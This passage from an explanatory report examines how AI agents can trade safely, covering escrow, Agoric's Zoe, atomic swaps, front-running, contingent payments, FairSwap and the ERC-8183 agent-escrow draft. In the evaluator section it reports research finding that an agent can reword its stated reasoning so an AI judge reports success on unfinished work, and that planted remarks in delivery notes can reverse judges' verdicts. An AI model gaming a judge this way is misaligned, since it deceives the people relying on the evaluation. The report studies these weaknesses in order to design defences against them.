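| Success | Yes | The swap took place, and no other purse changed |
| Failure | Yes | Nothing moved, because the purses did not match or one held too little |
| Failure | No | Genuine purses kept their balances, except any that a fake purse could already reach |
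| Success | No | Both money purses are fake, or both goods purses are, or all four are |

The last outcome surprised the researchers, including Miller, who had helped invent the escrow. A report of success does not prove that the traders were honest, because two fake purses that confirm each other as genuine pass every test. Drossopoulou and colleagues concluded that no escrow can rule this out.

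An honest trader still gets a useful guarantee. Suppose Alice's money purse and share purse are both genuine. If the escrow reports success, the swap took place, and Bob's purses must be genuine too because they passed the test deposits. If it reports failure, Bob's purses may be fake, but the swap did not take place and Alice's purses are at no more risk than before. She needs to know nothing about Bob's character, record or abilities.

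The guarantee for other people's purses is weaker than Drossopoulou and colleagues wanted. They describe a program that has access to a victim's purse and pays from it into any compatible purse it receives. A fake purse that can reach this program could pass it the empty escrow purse, and the victim would lose money without taking part in the trade. An AI agent that pays any plausible invoice would have much the same weakness.

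Drossopoulou and colleagues proved by hand, in 16 pages, that the simplified code meets their specification. The proof does not cover the 2013 program, in which the two transfers run at the same time and either trader can cancel. The researchers expected that known techniques could handle simultaneous steps and network errors.

### Zoe and offer safety

In the 2013 design, the contract's own code controls the escrow purses, so a mistake in that code can lose everything in them. Many blockchain contracts have the same weakness. *Offer Safety* (Sills, 2019) cites an automated analysis of nearly a million Ethereum contracts, which found quite a few that could lock up assets forever, send them to arbitrary users or delete themselves. One such flaw had already locked up about $100 million.

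Sills worked at Agoric, a smart-contract company where Miller was chief scientist. Miller and Dean Tribble, the company's chief executive, proposed that contracts should not hold assets. Agoric built this idea into Zoe, a framework that holds the assets itself, while each contract determines only who should get what.

A user starts by telling Zoe what they will give and what they want. In the example from Agoric's *Offer Safety* (2022), the user offers $100 for an event ticket. The trade then follows the steps in Agoric's *Zoe Overview*:

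1. The user sends Zoe the proposal and the $100, and Zoe holds the money.
2. Zoe passes the proposal to the contract, but not the money.
3. The contract applies its own rules and asks Zoe to reallocate the assets.
4. Zoe checks the request and carries it out only if it passes.
5. The contract closes the offer, and Zoe pays the user.

The main check in step 4 enforces offer safety, the rule that every user must get at least what they wanted or a full refund of what they gave. Zoe rejects a reallocation that takes the $100 without supplying a ticket. A contract may give a user more than the rule requires, such as both the ticket and a refund. Zoe also checks that the reallocation does not create or destroy assets.

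A contract could also harm users by never finishing, so by default they can leave whenever they like and collect whatever they are owed from Zoe. Agoric's *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed* describes a further safeguard that pays everyone automatically if a contract ends abruptly, though Agoric had not yet added it to its test network at the time.

Offer safety makes the weaker side's task much easier. Alice's agent would have to understand the whole contract on an ordinary contract host to be sure that her money is safe, but with Zoe it only has to get one short proposal right. Even if Bob's agent writes thousands of lines that Alice's agent cannot follow, the contract cannot take her $100 without giving her the ticket.

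But Zoe can protect only what the proposal mentions. Agoric explains that if a user leaves the "want" part empty, getting nothing counts as getting what they wanted. A contract could then keep that user's $100 without breaking the rule. A persuasive counterparty might therefore take an agent's money by talking it into submitting an incomplete proposal, without finding any flaw in the code.

The rule also does not decide who gets the gains from a trade. Suppose the buyer's agent offers its limit of $1,400 for the dataset in the running example, and the seller's agent asks for its minimum of $600. A contract could charge the buyer $1,400, pay the seller $600 and send the remaining $800 to the contract's author. Both traders get what their proposals asked for and the totals add up, so the reallocation satisfies offer safety. The agents can prevent this by both stating the price they agreed on,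 such as $1,000, instead of their limits, so that there is no money left over for the contract to divert.

Sills acknowledges this kind of gap when she says that an auction on Zoe might still choose the wrong winner. In *The Framework that Protects Your Assets*, Agoric makes the stronger claim that errors in a contract will at worst give users a full refund. That is true when a faulty auction cannot choose a winner, because everyone gets their bids back, but not when it chooses a winner and charges too much.

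Zoe has attracted fewer outside developers than Agoric hoped. In an open letter about staff cuts and a change of strategy, Agoric's chief executive wrote that the plan to recruit JavaScript programmers had "proved overly optimistic". The company turned to building its own product and said on its forum that it was not expecting outside developers to build on the platform for the time being. *The Agoric Road Ahead* (Mihailescu, 2025) describes the product, Ymax, as a way to manage investments across several blockchains with a single signature.

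Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (August 2026) reported that customers had placed more than $16 million through Ymax. Some investors therefore trust one company's product, but that is little evidence of how well offer safety works between rival agents. Agoric still maintains its blockchain, and its engineers released another upgrade in 2026. Polkachu's *Prop 119*, which lists the proposal to install that upgrade, gives an estimated date of 27 July.

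### Buying the dataset through escrow

All of these designs require both sides to trust the issuers, the host and the software that keeps references unforgeable. With Zoe, they can rely less on trusting each contract, but they must also trust Zoe itself. Every contract on the platform relies on Zoe's code, so a single flaw in it could expose them all. But experts can concentrate on checking that code, which is more realistic than checking every contract that two agents might write.

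If all these parts work, a more capable counterparty has no advantage in the swap itself. However persuasive Bob's agent is, and however much computing power it has, it cannot take Alice's $10 without giving up the seven shares. This improves on the gradual release of secrets, where the side with more computing power could stop early and come out ahead. But Bob's agent can still persuade Alice's agent to pay $10 for shares worth $4, and the escrow would carry out that trade just as reliably.

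A dataset is even harder to put through the escrow than a share. A share is an entry in an issuer's table, so Bob no longer has it once the issuer moves it to Alice, but a dataset is a file on the seller's computer. To trade it through the escrow, someone would have to issue a token that entitles the holder to download the file. If the seller issues the token, the buyer has to trust its own counterparty as an issuer. The escrow could swap $1,000 for a genuine token, and the seller could then refuse the download.

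An independent storage company could solve this by taking the file from the seller before issuing the token. The buyer would then be sure of getting the file, but not of getting good data, because a token records only who owns something.

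## What does a blockchain add, and what openings does it leave?

A blockchain runs an escrow program on many machines with different owners, so no single owner can keep both the money and the goods.

The idea of using programs to enforce agreements is older than blockchains. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) proposed using cryptography to protect agreements from breach by the parties and interference by outsiders. The vending machine is a simple precursor because it completes a sale without a shopkeeper.

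### Many hosts instead of one

On Ethereum, a payment into an escrow contract goes through these steps:

1. The agent signs a transaction, which is an instruction to the contract, and sends it to the network.
2. Every 12 seconds, one of the network's operators proposes a block, an ordered list of transactions.
3. The other operators run the transactions themselves, in the same order, and vote for the block only if they get the same results.
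4. With enough votes, the block becomes part of the shared record.

An operator that tries to divert the escrowed money fails at step 3, because its results differ from everyone else's. Engel, Herlihy and Xue (2021), in *Failure is (literally) an Option*, point out that contract code must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same results, so that operators who suspect one another can check each other's work.

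Traders no longer have to trust one host, but they do have to trust that:

- operators with most of the voting power follow the rules
- the network accepts valid transactions within a known time
- the contract's code does what they think it does
- whoever puts a block together does not abuse the power to choose its order

Nobody would corrupt most of a large network to steal $1,000. But a faster or better-informed counterparty has more opportunity to exploit the timing and order of transactions, which matter even in small trades.

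### A swap with two deadlines

One escrow program can hold both the money and the goods only if they are on the same blockchain, because a program on one chain cannot control or even read anything on another. When they are on different chains, the usual solution is an atomic swap, an exchange in which either both transfers happen or neither does. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020), a user called TierNolan first proposed the method on a Bitcoin forum. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) developed the theory.

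Suppose Alice wants to swap $1,000 in stablecoins for ten of Bob's tokens, which are worth $100 each. The stablecoins are on one blockchain (the dollar chain) and the tokens on another (the token chain). Alice's agent picks a long random number as a secret and computes its hash, a kind of fingerprint. Anyone who has the secret can compute the hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the secret. The swap then takes four steps:

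1. Alice locks her $1,000 in a contract on the dollar chain. The contract pays Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise refunds Alice.
2. Bob checks her contract and locks his ten tokens on the token chain, using the same hash. His contract pays Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise refunds Bob.
3. Alice sends the secret to Bob's contract and receives the tokens. The secret is now public.
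4. Bob copies the secret, sends it to Alice's contract and receives the $1,000.

To collect the tokens, Alice must publish the number that Bob needs to collect the money. The two blockchains serve as a third party, so the swap is consistent with Even and Yacobi's proof that two parties cannot swap fairly on their own.

| What goes wrong | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob never locks his tokens | $1,000, after 48 hours | 10 tokens |
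| Alice never publishes the secret | $1,000, after 48 hours | 10 tokens, after 24 hours |
| Alice collects, but Bob misses the 48-hour deadline | 10 tokens and $1,000 | Nothing |

Alice's contract must expire later than Bob's. If both expired after 24 hours, Alice could publish the secret in the last minute and take the tokens. Bob would have no time to use the secret, so Alice would also get her $1,000 back. The later deadline gives Bob at least 24 hours to use the secret. Alice also has to lock her money before Bob locks his tokens. Otherwise she could take the tokens without locking any money, because she already knows the secret.

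A day is a generous margin, since most blockchains confirm a transaction in under an hour. But Bob's agent has to be running and able to reach the dollar chain. However capable Alice's agent is, she cannot steal from Bob unless she keeps his agent offline for the whole day, in which case she ends up with both sides of the trade.

Herlihy extended the method to longer chains of trades. In his example, Alice pays Bob in one cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoin, and Carol signs over her Cadillac to Alice. Each contract in the sequence expires a little earlier than the one before it, so everyone has time to pass the secret on. Herlihy proved that a safe swap exists only if the transfers connect every party to every other. Otherwise some group would be paying outsiders who give it nothing in return, and would do better to keep its assets.

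### The free option

Herlihy assumes that both sides prefer a completed swap to a cancelled one, since they would not have agreed to it otherwise. But prices can change a lot in 24 hours.

Once Bob has locked his tokens, Alice can wait. Suppose the ten tokens are equally likely to be worth $1,040 or $960 by the end of the 24 hours.

- If they are worth $1,040, Alice publishes the secret. She pays $1,000 and gains $40.
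- If they are worth $960, she does nothing and gets her $1,000 back.

On average, Alice gains $20, or 2% of the trade, and Bob loses the same amount. In finance, the right to buy something at a fixed price until a set date is a call option, and buyers pay a fee for it, called the premium. Han, Lin and Yu (2019) showed in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* that an atomic swap gives Alice such an option without a premium.

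They estimated the option's value with a standard pricing model, which builds a tree of possible future prices from past volatility and works backwards to a fair premium. Using data from May 2018 to May 2019, they valued the one-day option at about 1% to 2.3% of the asset's value for eight pairs of cryptocurrencies, and about 0.3% for stock indices and ordinary currencies. These figures depend on that year's volatility, so they are only a rough guide to later markets.

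Alice can profit from the option without predicting anything, just by checking the price before the deadline. Forecasting helps her choose when to start a swap. If her agent can tell that the tokens are about to rise or fall by 10%, the option is worth $50 instead of $20. Speed helps less than forecasting does. If Alice's transaction misses the deadline, Bob gets his tokens back and can also use the secret to take her $1,000. A faster agent can safely wait a few minutes longer, but that adds little to an option that lasts a day.

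Shortening Alice's deadline from 24 hours to one would cut the option's value from $20 to about $4, because the value grows roughly with the square root of the time. But she would then be more likely to miss the deadline because of a busy network.

### Making both sides pay for walking away

Han and colleagues proposed that Alice deposit a premium, which Bob receives if she lets the swap lapse. This protects Bob but not Alice, and Bob has an option too. After Alice locks her $1,000, he can wait to see whether his tokens rise in price. If they do, he can keep them and leave her money stuck for 48 hours.

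Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, designed a swap in which both sides deposit premiums. Neither contract can determine who caused a failure. If nobody collects Alice's $1,000, the contract on the dollar chain cannot check whether Bob never locked his tokens or Alice never published the secret. It therefore gives Bob's premium to Alice in both cases, and Alice's premium has to be large enough to offset that payment when she is at fault.

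Suppose Alice should receive $10 if Bob walks away, and Bob should receive $20 if Alice does. Bob deposits $10, and Alice deposits $30.

| What happens | Alice's $30 | Bob's $10 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap succeeds | Returned | Returned | Nobody pays |
| Bob walks away after Alice locks her $1,000 | Returned | Goes to Alice | Bob pays $10 |
| Alice walks away after both sides lock | Goes to Bob | Goes to Alice | Alice pays $20 |

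Xue and Herlihy mainly wanted to compensate the honest side, and a premium of this size would not always stop Alice from walking away. If the tokens fall to $960, completing the swap costs her $40, while abandoning it costs only the $20 premium. She would still gain $10 per swap on average. Her gain would fall to zero if she had to pay $40 for walking away, or pay Bob $20 whether or not the swap succeeded. Han and colleagues describe a version of the second arrangement for traders who want an option.

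The premiums create a smaller version of the same problem, since someone has to deposit first and the other side may then leave. Traders can protect a large premium with a smaller one, and that one with a still smaller one. Xue and Herlihy conclude that this can make the risk as small as the traders like but can't eliminate it. The extra steps also take time. If each step takes up to 12 hours, the longest deadline goes from 36 hours to 72.

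Premiums also don't make the two sides equally capable. Setting one requires an estimate of how volatile the tokens will be, and if Bob's agent relies on last year's prices while Alice's agent foresees a volatile day, Alice will pay too little for the option.

### The object-capability objection

Developers in the object-capability tradition, which produced the escrow exchange, see the free option as a flaw in the whole approach. In *Trains, Hotels, and Async*, a 2019 talk, Agoric's Dean Tribble criticised systems that lock assets in several places and then coordinate a joint decision, because the "last participant is an uncompensated option". Whoever commits last still has a choice after everyone else has committed.

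Tribble's alternative is to treat the option as a separate product. Suppose a traveller wants both a train ticket and a hotel room, or neither, and the two are on different blockchains. The traveller's agent asks each seller for an option, which is a right to buy at a fixed price for a limited time. The seller puts the ticket or room in escrow for that period. Once the agent has both options, it decides on its own computer whether to use both or let both expire.

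The traveller can still choose last, but this arrangement makes that power visible, so the hotel can charge for it. The arrangement also suits agents comparing several trips, since they can collect overlapping options and pick the best combination. The hotel still has to work out what to charge, which is easier for a seller that forecasts demand well.

The same problem has come up in the design of Ethereum. Specialised firms called builders put together most blocks and pay operators to propose them. The two sides deal through intermediaries called relays, which both have to trust. A planned upgrade, Glamsterdam, would remove the need for relays. Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025), in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*, found that it would also give builders a free option. After committing to a block, a builder would have about eight seconds in which it could still withhold some of the data.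 If prices moved against its own trades in that time, it could use this to make the whole block fail, along with everyone else's transactions.

Mazorra and colleagues applied this to blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of blocks on average, but in up to 6% on the most volatile days. They propose a shorter window or a penalty. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that developers had scheduled the upgrade for a test network on 15 December but had not set a date for the main network.

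### Front-running

A transaction often waits in a public pool before it enters a block. Anyone can read it there, which makes front-running possible. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied bots that front-ran trades on decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts for trading tokens.

The bots offered higher fees for earlier places and often bid against each other. In one contest, a bot raised its bid from 25.00 to 28.75, and a rival answered with 28.81 just 55 milliseconds later. The block's producer chooses the order, so it doesn't need to bid. Daian and colleagues warned that these profits could tempt producers to rewrite recent blocks, which would undermine the record that every contract on the chain relies on.

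The sandwich attack is a common form of front-running. Many exchange contracts hold a reserve of tokens and raise the price with each purchase. A bot that sees a large order can buy just before it and sell just after it. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trader who spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO on 10 May 2025. Because a bot had bought first, the trader received about 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, almost 6% less. The bot took in about $128. Such attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

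Front-running works only if the result of a trade depends on its place in the queue. In the swap between Alice and Bob, a bot could copy Alice's secret from the public pool, but Bob's contract would still send the tokens to Alice. An escrow that pays a fixed $1,000 to a named seller is safe for the same reason. On an exchange, an agent can set the minimum amount it will accept, and the trade fails if it would get less. A bot can still push the result down to that minimum, so an agent that sets it too low can lose money.

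### Private routes

Many traders now try to avoid front-running by keeping their transactions out of the public pool. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks between July 2023 and June 2026 on six blockchains that offer some protection of this kind.

| Blockchain | What traders rely on | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Operators of upcoming blocks | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
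| Tron | First-come, first-served order | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private routes to builders | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | One company's ordering computer | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | One company's ordering computer | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | Operators of upcoming blocks | 0 | 0 | – |

Tron's pool of pending transactions is public, but transactions are supposed to run in the order they arrive. The attacks are consistent with bots spotting a trade and trying to get their own to the block producer first, so a fast connection gives them an advantage instead of a high fee.

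On Ethereum, all seven bots seem to belong to one operator. About 63% of the trades they targeted had gone through auctions that show pending trades to bidders, who compete to trade immediately afterwards and share the proceeds with the user. Some auctions hide part of each trade, but a bidder can match entries from two auctions and learn more than either reveals alone. Others show approved bidders all the information and rely on them not to misuse it. Heimbach and colleagues could not prove that the attacker got its information from these auctions.

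Some attackers on Base did not need to see pending trades because their victims behaved so predictably. Hiding pending trades does not help against a counterparty that can forecast them. An AI agent that rebalances its principal's holdings at the same time every day could be vulnerable to the same attack.

Counts of these attacks vary with the method. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined rollups, which are blockchains such as Base and Arbitrum, and found that most trades that looked like sandwiches were not real attacks. On Ethereum, the true number may be higher than the table shows. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,237. One address suffered 28 of them. Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots with at least 100 attacks, so they would have missed occasional attackers.

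### Committing first and revealing later

Another defence is to hide the content of a trade until its place in the order is fixed. Suppose several agents are bidding for exclusive rights to a dataset:

1. Each agent chooses a bid and a long random number. It publishes a hash of the two together, along with a deposit.
2. After bidding closes, each agent publishes its bid and its random number.
3. The contract recomputes each hash, rejects any bid that does not match, and picks the winner.

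The random number keeps a rival from learning a bid early, no matter how fast the rival is or how much computing power it could realistically have. Without it, the rival could hash all 801 whole-dollar prices from $600 to $1,400 and see which one matched.

The method has drawbacks. *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) lists an extra round of messages, more delay, and the risk that someone blocks a bidder's second message. The method also creates another free option, because a bidder can watch others reveal their bids before deciding whether to reveal its own. To deter this, the deposit has to be worth more than the bidder could gain by staying silent. The timed commitments described earlier would also solve this, since the other bidders could force the bid open.

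Encrypted pools apply the same idea to ordinary trades without requiring a second message from the trader. In one common design, a group of operators shares a decryption key, fixes the order of the encrypted transactions, and only then decrypts them. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay*, a 2026 analysis of encrypted pools, explains that anyone who reacts to the decrypted trades is too late for that batch. Someone could still react in time if the system accepts transactions after fixing the order, or lets traders submit programs in advance that respond to other people's trades. Users must also trust the operators not to collude and decrypt early.

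Encryption can worsen the problem of the builders' free option by reducing what builders earn from ordering transactions. Mazorra and colleagues found that builders are more likely to abandon a block when these earnings are lower, because they have less to lose.

### Leaving less to decide later

In all of these cases, a counterparty that is faster or forecasts better gains when the other side commits before it is decided whether the trade goes ahead, what the price will be, or whose transaction runs first. Two agents trading the $1,000 dataset can settle most of this in advance by using one blockchain, naming the seller in the contract, and fixing the price in stablecoins. If they instead agreed on a price of ten volatile tokens and gave the seller a day to deliver, the seller's agent could wait and sell the data elsewhere if the tokens fell in value.

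A short deadline also limits how long the seller can wait, but it can hurt a slower buyer. If the buyer's agent has only ten minutes to inspect the file before the money goes out, a seller that disguises bad data well is more likely to get paid for it.

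## Who decides whether the work was done, and what recourse is there?

A buyer's agent needs no time for inspection if a program can check the goods before any money moves. A program can check the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, or a file whose hash the buyer already has from a source it trusts. In the simplest arrangement, the seller sends the item to an escrow contract, which checks it and pays. But anyone can read what a public blockchain stores, so the buyer would be paying for something that everyone else gets free. Storage is also expensive. *FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) puts the cost of storing one megabyte on Ethereum at more than $500.

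### Paying for a key

A method from 2011, the zero-knowledge contingent payment, avoids both problems. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, explain the method with the sale of a Sudoku solution:

1. The seller encrypts the solution with a key and computes the key's hash.
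2. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted solution, the hash, and a zero-knowledge proof that the solution is correct and that the hash belongs to the key.
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment in a contract, which pays the seller for publishing a key with that hash.
4. The seller publishes the key and collects the money. The buyer uses the key to decrypt the solution.

The blockchain only has to check one hash, and outsiders who see the key don't have the encrypted solution. If the seller encrypted rubbish, the proof would fail before the buyer had locked any money.

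The setup made these proofs vulnerable, because whoever chooses their starting values can plant a back door. An early implementation let the buyer choose them, since the buyer had to be convinced. Campanelli and colleagues wrote a dishonest buyer program that picked values that made the proof leak, and it obtained the content of a Sudoku square without paying. They proposed several repairs, such as having both sides generate the values together. Eckey (2020) reports in *Blockchain Scalability through Secure Optimistic Protocols* that other researchers later found an attack on one of the repaired versions. A counterparty that is better at cryptography could exploit flaws like these before anyone else knew about them.

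Some services need a different method because the proof itself is what the buyer wants. Suppose a storage company sells proof that it still has a customer's files. If it first proves that it could supply such a proof, the customer already knows the company has the files and has no reason to pay. Campanelli and colleagues instead have the company prove that if it has the files, it knows the key that unlocks the payment, and if it doesn't have them, it almost certainly doesn't know the key. The customer learns whether the company has the files only when the company collects the payment.

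### A short proof of cheating

Zero-knowledge proofs about large files took a lot of computing when Dziembowski and colleagues designed FairSwap. Their contract treats the seller's file as correct unless the buyer proves otherwise, because proving one mistake takes much less computing than proving that there are none.

Suppose the file has eight parts, and the buyer knows the file's overall hash. To compute that hash, a program hashes the parts in pairs, hashes the four results in pairs, and then hashes the last two together, which makes seven steps. The sale goes as follows:

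1. The seller's agent encrypts the eight parts and the results of all seven steps, and sends them to the buyer's agent. It gives the contract a commitment to the key.
2. The buyer's agent locks the $1,000 in the contract.
3. The seller's agent publishes the key.
4. The buyer's agent decrypts everything and repeats the calculation. If every step matches, it confirms the delivery and the contract pays the seller.
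5. If the file is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too. The buyer's agent sends the contract the inputs and the claimed result of that step, with short proofs that they came from the seller. The contract repeats the step, finds the mistake and refunds the buyer.

If the buyer's agent does nothing before the deadline, the seller gets the money, so the buyer's agent has to stay online. The proof of cheating stays short even for large files, because doubling the number of parts adds only one hash to each of the short proofs.

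Eckey reports costs of €0.56 for a sale without a dispute and about €1.07 for a dispute. A cheated buyer gets the price back but not the fees, and *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) warns that proving misbehaviour can be expensive. Eckey suggests that the seller also put up a deposit to compensate the buyer. A dispute also reveals the disputed parts to everyone who can read the blockchain.

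A seller can't use persuasion or computing power to get past a correct hash check, but the buyer needs a source for the hash. A film studio could publish the hash of its film. For a new dataset, the seller is probably the only source, and a match then proves only that the seller delivered the file it hashed, which could be full of duplicates. FairSwap also works with other tests, such as one that counts rows and rejects duplicates. But no such test can establish that survey respondents told the truth, and a more capable seller could generate false data that passes.

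### Escrow with an evaluator

When it takes judgement to tell whether work was done, someone has to make that judgement. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the agent escrow standard mentioned earlier. It dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November.

A client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. The client also names a provider, either immediately or later. The job is then always in one of six states:

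| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The two sides are settling the price | The client pays into escrow or cancels |
| Funded | The contract holds the money | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | The provider has reported that the work is done | The evaluator approves or rejects it |
| Completed | The contract has paid the provider, minus any fee | Nothing |
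| Rejected | The contract has refunded any money it held | Nothing |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a decision, and the client has the money back | Nothing |

The client can't withdraw the money once the job is funded, which protects a provider that has started work. But the contract receives only a short reference to the work, such as a hash. The evaluator has to get the file and judge it, and the evaluator's decision is final.

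Delay favours the client, because anyone can trigger a refund if the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, even when the provider submitted the work on time. A client that already has the dataset would then get its $1,000 back as well. The client may also act as evaluator, in which case the provider is again delivering first to a buyer who can refuse to pay.

A client can get the same result with a hook, an optional program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Crapis and colleagues made sure that hooks can't block refunds, and they advise clients to check the hooks they use. The provider has more reason to check, because a dishonest client could choose a hook that blocks approval until the deadline and then take the refund.

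The draft's sample code differs from its written rules in at least one important way. The rules require the client to state the price it expects when it pays, and the contract to reject the payment if the price has changed. The sample code omits this check. A provider's agent that saw the client's payment waiting in the public pool could therefore raise the price from $1,000 to $1,400 just before the payment went through, provided the client had allowed the contract to withdraw that much.

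An administrator can replace the sample code while it holds other people's money, so both sides have to trust the administrator. If the administrator sets a fee for evaluators, the evaluators earn it only when they approve the work, which gives them a reason to approve bad work.

### Who picks the evaluator?

Under ERC-8183, the client names the evaluator, and a provider that objects to the choice can decline the job. Each side therefore has to decide whether an unfamiliar address belongs to someone neutral. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum described a case in which the provider and the evaluator are secretly the same person. The evaluator approves the work, the provider gets paid, the client gets nothing, and the record looks normal. This scheme costs little when new identities are almost free.

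An independent evaluator can still take a bribe. A seller that has sent a worthless file gains $1,000 if the evaluator approves it, so the seller would pay almost that much for approval. Crapis and colleagues suggest that evaluators of valuable jobs put up a deposit. If the client can prove one bribe in four, and a caught evaluator loses the deposit but keeps the bribe, the deposit has to be about $4,000 to deter a $1,000 bribe.

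An AI model is a cheap evaluator, but the party it judges may be able to influence it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes how an agent can change its stated reasoning, without changing its actions, to make an AI judge more likely to report success on an unfinished task.

Letting the judge gather its own evidence does not fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could, for example, open a database and count the rows an agent had moved. A casual remark from someone who had only skimmed the work and thought it might be unfinished reversed about one in ten of the judges' correct verdicts, even though it had no bearing on the right answer. The judges still collected the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the remark. Simple countermeasures did not reliably prevent this. In a trade, either side could slip such a remark into a complaint or a delivery note,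 and a more persuasive agent would presumably find more effective ones. The judge should therefore see as little as possible beyond the specification and the delivered work.

An evaluator can combine several models. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion tested one that used Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two models confirmed the work and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected the job.

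The voting rule greatly affects how often a panel of models rejects good work. Suppose each of three models wrongly rejects good work 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three have to approve, they will reject about 27% of good deliveries. A majority vote will reject fewer than 3%, but it will let more bad work through than a unanimous vote. Real models may make the same mistakes, especially when they all read the same misleading note, and a panel then helps much less.

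The evaluator can also be a smart contract. It could draw a panel at random after delivery, so the seller would not know in advance whom to bribe. Or it could run a fixed expert program that both sides have approved, as discussed later with proof-carrying contracts.

### Deposits on both sides

Another design uses no evaluator and relies on both sides having something to lose. Suppose the buyer puts the $1,000 price and a $1,000 deposit into escrow, and the seller adds a $1,000 deposit. The contract holds the $3,000 and pays out only if both sides sign. The seller then delivers the data.

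| After delivery | Buyer receives from escrow | Seller receives from escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign the agreed payout | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Either side refuses for good | $0 | $0 |
| Both sign a payout with a $500 rebate | $1,500 | $1,500 |

If the agreed payout is the only one possible, a buyer that has received good data does best to sign, because it can't get its deposit back otherwise. Honest signing is then an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because the payout needs both signatures.

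The design has a serious weakness if the two sides can renegotiate. If the buyer refuses to sign, it loses $1,000 and the seller loses $2,000. The buyer's agent can therefore threaten not to sign unless it gets a rebate, and the seller is better off paying any rebate below $2,000 than being refused. Two equally patient bargainers might evenly split the $3,000 that signing saves them, which means a rebate of $500. The seller would then earn $500 for a dataset that cost $600 to supply. A seller's agent that expects this will not trade.

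The threat works only if the seller believes it. If the buyer's agent is sure the seller will never grant a rebate, its best choice is to sign. Honest signing is therefore still an equilibrium when the seller can commit to refusing every rebate, but extortion is also an equilibrium when the buyer can commit to demanding one.

The more patient side also gets more of the money. In a bargaining model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and delay makes the money worth less to both. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is proportional to how fast the money loses value for the other side. If it loses value three times as fast for the seller as for the buyer, perhaps because the seller needs the cash for its next job, the buyer gets three quarters of the $3,000. This amounts to a rebate of $1,250, which is more than the price.

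Wealth has a similar effect. Losing $1,000 could ruin a small seller, while a large buyer might treat the same loss as an investment. If refusing to sign once persuades three later sellers to give $500 rebates, the buyer comes out $500 ahead. A more capable agent could also work out how long its counterparty can wait.

Changing the size of the deposits does not solve the problem. After delivery, a refusal would cost both sides the same if the buyer's deposit were $1,000 larger than the seller's. Before delivery, the seller can make the threat by holding back the data while the buyer's money is stuck. The buyer is still waiting for data worth $1,400 and the seller still has to spend $600, so a refusal would cost both sides the same only if the seller's deposit were $1,000 larger than the buyer's. No pair of deposits can meet both conditions. A deadline that refunds everyone would end the standoff,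 but the buyer could take the data and wait for the refund.

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a related contract in which the buyer must accept the delivery or complain. If the buyer never responds, both deposits and the payment stay locked permanently. If the seller sends garbage, both sides lose their deposits and the buyer also loses the payment. With the amounts above, a malicious seller could give up $1,000 to cost an honest buyer $2,000.

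Evidence that a program can check helps prevent this kind of extortion. In *FileBounty* (2020), the seller delivers a file in chunks. If the buyer reports a bad chunk, the seller must prove to the contract that it has the right one, and the contract adjusts the payout accordingly. The buyer therefore can't hold up the money with a false complaint. But this works only when the contract can check whether the file is the right one, so FairSwap's limits apply here too.

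### Bonds and challenge periods

Holding an agent's fee in escrow is not enough when the agent can do more damage than the fee would cover. An agent hired for $20 to tidy a database could delete thousands of customer records.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed a system called Recourse for such cases. It works as follows:

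1. Before the agent starts, its operator registers a contract that fixes what the agent may touch, how to undo its mistakes, which losses the operator will cover and how to calculate the payout. The operator also locks up a bond, which is a deposit to pay for damage.
2. The agent acts, and the software that connects it to the database signs a record of what changed.
3. If something goes wrong, the system first tries to repair it, for example by restoring a backup, and signs a record of what is still missing.
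4. The customer claims the remaining loss and adds a deposit. For a limited time, anyone who thinks the claim is false can dispute it by putting up a deposit too.
5. If nobody disputes the claim, the contract pays it from the bond. Disputed or unclear claims go to an arbitrator.

The signed records matter more than the blockchain here. If the damage formula needs only a row count and the hours of downtime, and the database company signs both numbers, the parties have little left to dispute. If only the operator's own software signed them, Recourse sends the claim to arbitration, because the operator could have forged the record.

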